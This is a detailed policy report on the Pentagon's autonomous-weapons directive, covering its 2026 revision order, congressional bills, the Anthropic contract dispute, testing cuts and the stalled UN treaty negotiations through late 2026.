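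The order left the senior review in place. It concerned the limits that a vendor can write into a contract, whereas the directive is a limit that the Pentagon places on itself, beyond what the law requires. But the Pentagon's internal checks become more important when a vendor accepts "any lawful use", because the vendor can no longer refuse an autonomous weapon that the officials approve or never review.

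The order's effect became clear in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and the Pentagon rejected those limits on February 27. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the decision a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on developing weapons. Liang described the Pentagon's measures against the company in February and March as coercive and unprecedented.

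Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons if the officials approve them. The Pentagon rejected that limit and so kept an option its own policy already allowed. The rejection does not show that the officials would approve a bad weapon, because the Pentagon could object to a company's veto over military operations and still mean to apply its own review strictly. A later White House memorandum took the same position on vetoes, stating that no commercial entity should be able to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Human Rights Watch's conclusion goes further than the contract dispute alone can support. Even so, the Pentagon was asking others to rely on an internal process whose results it would not disclose.

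An unnamed Defense Department official also misstated what that process requires, telling NOTUS in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The statement reassured the public about a safeguard that the directive does not contain, and it repeated one of the myths that Horowitz had tried to correct a year earlier.

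### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, and it requires a review of the directive every year. According to the White House, the update is meant to keep up with AI's changing capabilities and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The update must also fit the memorandum's general policy on AI. That policy directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the memorandum elsewhere includes criticism of undue bureaucracy under previous administrations. But the policy also calls for rigorous testing and for reliable, controllable systems, and it keeps commanders accountable.

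The memorandum does not settle whether the senior review will continue. Officials could cite it to abolish the approvals as an unnecessary barrier or to keep them as part of rigorous testing. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed", which is closer to supervising a weapon than to approving each of its targets. The memorandum also announced a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules.

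Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated six months after officials write it, which is the best reason for frequent revision. An annual review would help, but it would also give each year's leadership a scheduled chance to loosen the approvals. Horowitz was not very worried about an update. He said that the Pentagon had written the 2023 text to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

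Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, was less trusting. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked six questions and requested answers by June 26. He wanted to know how the new text would prevent friendly fire, what protected civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. His most unusual point was that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing friendly troops or local civilians so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to the United States. This argument may persuade people unmoved by the ethical case, because it implies that slow, thorough testing protects American military power as well as civilians.

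Gallego copied two officials on the letter, including Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office must give one of the three approvals required before development. Gallego asked six questions, but none was about how many weapons the officials had reviewed, refused or exempted by waiver. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had received no reply.

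As of December 5, 2026, three months after the deadline, no updated directive had appeared in public, so the 2023 directive remained the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. Section 251 requires it to tell the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, so lawmakers could know of a new version before the public does.

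### The draft defence bill for fiscal 2027

On June 10, while the Pentagon was revising the directive, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence authorisation act that would write the existing review process into law and specify criteria for testing, as Liang reported. If the act passed, the Pentagon could no longer abolish the approvals by revising the directive.

The draft is also more specific about human judgment than the directive is. Weapons would have to allow operators to supervise them, include a way to intervene or stop them, and have fail-safes for manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. As NOTUS observed, the bill still does not detail what human judgment would look like. It lists equipment and records, but not how much a commander must know or decide before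 an attack. The 2023 directive lets officials approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises after launch. Read literally, the draft's requirement to allow supervision and intervention would rule out a missile that searches for its target where communications are jammed, which is the use that Horowitz and other supporters care about most. How far the requirement reaches would depend on the final wording.

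The incident repository, which would collect data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, may be the most useful provision for learning what happens in practice. Senior officials review a weapon before troops receive it. A record of what went wrong afterwards would let lawmakers compare the officials' confidence with the results, but only if lawmakers can see it. NOTUS reported that the Pentagon would have to report incidents to Congress, along with details of its AI safety testing.

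Liang noted that the committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The only categorical ban he described in the draft would bar the Pentagon from using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The House Armed Services Committee would tell the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave it more discretion. The House version reaches further in one respect, because it would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". At present, software that only suggests targets to people is not a weapon, so the senior review does not apply to it, no matter how many strikes follow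 from its suggestions.

The provisions on autonomous weapons were still a proposal on September 1. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In the Senate, a motion to limit debate on taking up the committee's bill failed on July 14, by 50 votes to 46. Senators moved to take it up again on July 27, and LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) still listed that as the last action on September 1.

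### Fewer testers and a new command

The Senate draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees testing under combat-like conditions, responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reported. Hegseth had already ordered its reorganisation in May 2025. An August letter from the U.S. Senate (2026) cites a Military Times report on a government watchdog's warning that the push to field weapons faster could outpace the Pentagon's oversight.

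The cut affects the existing review as well as the proposed law. Before fielding, the three officials must verify that the weapon has been assessed in realistic tests, and the testing office sits on the working group that prepares their papers. The services run many tests themselves, so testing would continue with a smaller central office, but fewer people outside the services could challenge a favourable result. The officials could keep all their powers and still have less evidence when they sign. Horowitz's trust in the military's concern for reliability also depends on someone measuring that reliability.

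The number of weapons that need review could grow quickly. The administration asked for $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons, up from $225 million the year before, according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*. Much of that money may go to drones that don't need the senior review. But the directive sends every weapon that does to the same few officials, and a long queue would give the services a stronger reason to seek waivers or classify borderline weapons as semi-autonomous.

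Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced a larger organisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on September 30. It is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters and would have some of the powers of an armed service. A November 30 memorandum gives the Pentagon until January 7, 2027, to send the president its choice of commander and until October 1, 2027, to bring the command to initial capability, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

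A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, so lawmakers can attach conditions such as the Senate draft's testing rules. The officials in charge of the project have planned for Congress not acting, noting in their memorandum that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for consulting Congress about the command's powers to buy weapons. The milestones Vincent reported do not include an update to Directive 3000.09.

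## The directive in the international debate on autonomous weapons

The directive governs only the weapons that the Pentagon develops, buys and uses. Diplomats have discussed whether other countries should follow the same rules, or stricter ones, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate agreements called protocols. Its five protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and lasers designed to blind people, among other subjects. Campaigners and many governments want a sixth on autonomous weapons.

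### The forum and the two camps

The CCW has 128 parties, among them the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so a protocol agreed there could reach the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons. But the parties decide by consensus. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) explains that any single country can block an agreement, which tends to reduce deals to the minimum that every country will accept.

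Informal expert meetings began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts replaced them in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The group has never had a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Many states want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The United States, Russia and several others argue that existing law already covers these weapons and that each state should apply it through its own procedures. The United States has nevertheless written detailed voluntary standards and promoted them abroad, while Russia has resisted almost any new text. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) cites a November 2026 Guardian report that Washington largely favoured leaving controls to individual states.

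A government that considers national measures on autonomous weapons sufficient needs an example of its own to cite. The directive gave the United States one in 2012, when few other governments had published anything comparable, and the 2023 revision gave American diplomats a newer text to cite.

### The Political Declaration and the draft articles

On February 16, 2023, three weeks after the new directive took effect, the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. The declaration listed 12 practices for states to adopt voluntarily. Several resemble parts of the directive:

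| Matter | 2023 directive | February 2023 declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | all military AI, including weapons |
| Human role | "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | "appropriate levels of human judgment" in developing, deploying and using military AI |
| Senior officials | three must approve certain weapons, twice | they should oversee "high-consequence" uses |
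| Law | legal review of every weapon covered | effective steps, "such as legal reviews" |
| Nuclear weapons | no specific rule | human control over decisions to use them |
| Force | binding on the Pentagon | voluntary |

The declaration covers much more than the directive, since it extends to software that only advises people. It sets a lower standard for senior officials, who can oversee a programme without having to approve or refuse it.

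Ousman Noor of Stop Killer Robots called this declaration backwards. The campaign wanted a treaty with prohibitions, and the declaration offered neither. A week later, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, so the two approaches were in competition. Even so, "backwards" is hard to defend, since most armed forces had promised very little before the declaration. Noor's criticism works better as a warning that governments might sign the declaration and then feel they had done enough, though Austria and Ireland endorsed it and kept pressing for a treaty.

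More than 50 states eventually endorsed a revised version, published in November 2023, that no longer mentioned nuclear weapons. It also replaced "appropriate levels of human judgment" with only a call for personnel to exercise "appropriate care". The United States had defended the phrase about human judgment at the CCW for years, but left it out of the text on military AI for which it won the most support.

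In March 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons to the CCW's expert group. The draft used the new directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system. It would have prohibited weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those designed to attack civilians or certain to cause civilian harm out of proportion to any military gain. For other autonomous weapons it called for measures to let commanders anticipate and control an attack's effects as the law requires. These included limits on targets, duration and area, along with testing, training and legal review.

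The draft articles included a list of prohibited weapons, which the directive does not, but international humanitarian law already forbade everything on the list. A drone that hunts for any tank of a given model, or a weapon that selects enemy soldiers as targets, would have remained permissible if its users could meet the legal requirements. The articles show that the United States could accept the word "prohibited" in an international text so long as the prohibition added little to existing law.

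### Can a national policy stand in for a treaty?

The best argument for relying on national policy is that international limits would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a warship's guns, but a weapon's autonomy lies largely in its software. A drone that waits for an operator to choose a target may choose its own after an update. To check compliance, inspectors would need access to targeting code that no military wants a rival to read, and they would need it again after every change. The Pentagon's own reviewers can at least demand the code and the test results.

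Disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon adds to the difficulty of a treaty. Mark Gubrud and the Pentagon disagreed about whether one American missile was autonomous, though both could examine the same public description of it. Governments with opposing interests could disagree about hundreds of weapons. Careful states might also obey a treaty and lose useful weapons while others cheated or never joined. Russia's record at the CCW gives reason to take this risk seriously.

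Verification is a problem for national policy as well as for a treaty. Foreign governments cannot check whether the Pentagon follows the directive, and Americans outside the government know little more. States have not usually made verification a condition for limiting how they fight. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, for example, has no inspectors. A treaty without inspections would still give governments a shared rule to cite when a weapon's use comes to light, as they do with other violations of the laws of war. The argument from definitions is also somewhat weaker now that the United States and its allies have put a definition into their own draft.

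Supporters of a treaty reply that a national policy binds no other country. Even if the Pentagon refused every unreliable autonomous weapon, American troops and foreign civilians would still face whatever other armies built. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, made a related point in November 2026, when he cited the risk that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible. A treaty would not stop every armed group from obtaining them, but it could restrict what governments sell.

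The other objection is that a government can undo its own policy, as the June 2026 order to rewrite the directive showed. States can also leave treaties. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* recorded that several countries were reportedly planning in late 2025 to withdraw from the convention banning anti-personnel mines. But a state that leaves a treaty has to announce it, and withdrawal from the CCW takes effect only a year later, whereas the Pentagon can change its directive before telling Congress.

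Blinding lasers offer a precedent for combining a national policy with a treaty. On September 1, 1995, Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and said the department supported negotiations on a ban. CCW states adopted their protocol on blinding lasers the following month. The American policy made the treaty easier to reach, and the treaty extended the rule to other states. However, the Pentagon could give up those lasers without losing much military capability, whereas it regards autonomy as central to a possible war with China. The directive also contains no prohibition for other states to copy.

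The critics have the better case on this narrow question. A national policy can govern one country's weapons in more detail than a treaty could, but it cannot hold other countries to the same limits. Human Rights Watch made this argument in March 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when it called on governments to negotiate binding rules. A treaty's effect would depend on which countries joined, and the votes and talks since 2023 are not encouraging.

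### The votes at the United Nations

Treaty supporters took the issue to the UN General Assembly in 2023, partly because no state has a veto there. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind members, but they show governments' positions.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons on December 22, 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2023). The United States voted in favour, while Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against (Arab News, *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2023). The resolution expressed concern about the weapons but did not order negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2024) urged the countries that had approved it to promote a treaty, but the United States did not intend to do so.

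In December 2024 support for the resolution rose to 166 votes, with 3 against and 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among those that abstained. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. The resolution led to informal consultations in May 2025, which 96 states attended.

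The American position changed the next year, under the Trump administration. The United States joined Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against the Assembly's 2025 resolution, which passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, including China's. The resolution asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

That phrase may explain some of the American opposition, but the text was hardly radical. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, written after the preliminary committee vote that November, called the resolution a modest approach and regretted that it did not arrange further consultations. In the same session, the United States also voted against a separate resolution that only set up informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI. Washington seems to have turned against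 the UN process more generally, not only the idea of a treaty.

The 2023 directive was in force, unchanged, for all three votes. A government could cite it as a reason either to take part in international rule-making or to stay out, so other states could infer little about American diplomacy from the fact that it remained in force.

Support continued elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported another vote in October 2026, a month before the CCW's review conference.

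### The 2026 deadline and the review conference

In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for states to conclude a treaty by 2026. He wanted it to ban lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. That November, the CCW's parties more cautiously asked their expert group to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

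The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair revised as the talks went on. The draft adopted the two-tier approach, and its working definition was close to the directive's. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft.

The group finished its work in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. This was an achievement after more than a decade of argument, but Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described the group's report as heavily watered down and said Russia and the United States had both weakened it. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, and his account of the talks is the most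 detailed.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, was to decide what to do next. An Ireland-led coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for a strict mandate to negotiate. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reported that the coalition wanted experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. The United Kingdom, a sponsor of the March 2023 articles, did not join the coalition. The International Committee of the Red Cross counted more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations.

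Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates met informally for the rest of the week. According to Løvold, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed alternatives to all its main provisions. One alternative would have replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the wording of the mandate the expert group had just completed.

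The majority then made concessions through Friday night. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", and later "an instrument". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" something including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028.

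Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News. The hopeful reading has some basis, since the new mandate is for an instrument rather than only elements of one. But states have not agreed that the instrument will be binding or prohibit anything, and any party can still block it. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, will not see his 2026 goal met.

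Campaigners blamed both Russia and the United States. The reports attribute the last and most damaging deletions to Russia, so the conference would probably not have launched treaty negotiations even with American support. American opposition still mattered because it meant that Russia was not the only major military power opposed to negotiations.

Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if talks there remained blocked. Their model would be the Oslo Process, in which willing governments negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW. Rauf thought the choice would depend on what the next two years of talks produced, while Løvold thinks it is already time to leave.

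If the majority that favors a treaty negotiated one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, it would avoid the veto, but the countries whose weapons worry it most would probably not take part. The United States and Russia never joined the cluster munitions convention. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still influence them by making their allies reluctant to host or buy such weapons, but American forces would continue to follow the directive.

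### What Trump and Xi said

The two leading AI powers discussed the subject separately that month, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

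US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks recorded that agreement.

An understanding between two governments is much easier to reach than one in the CCW, because only two governments have to agree. But Bessent's words could mean very different things. If a person must approve each attack, the agreement is stricter than the directive and would rule out many of the weapons that the senior review exists to assess. If a commander's decision to launch the weapon is enough, the directive already satisfies the agreement. Without a written text, neither government can show that the other accepted the stricter meaning.
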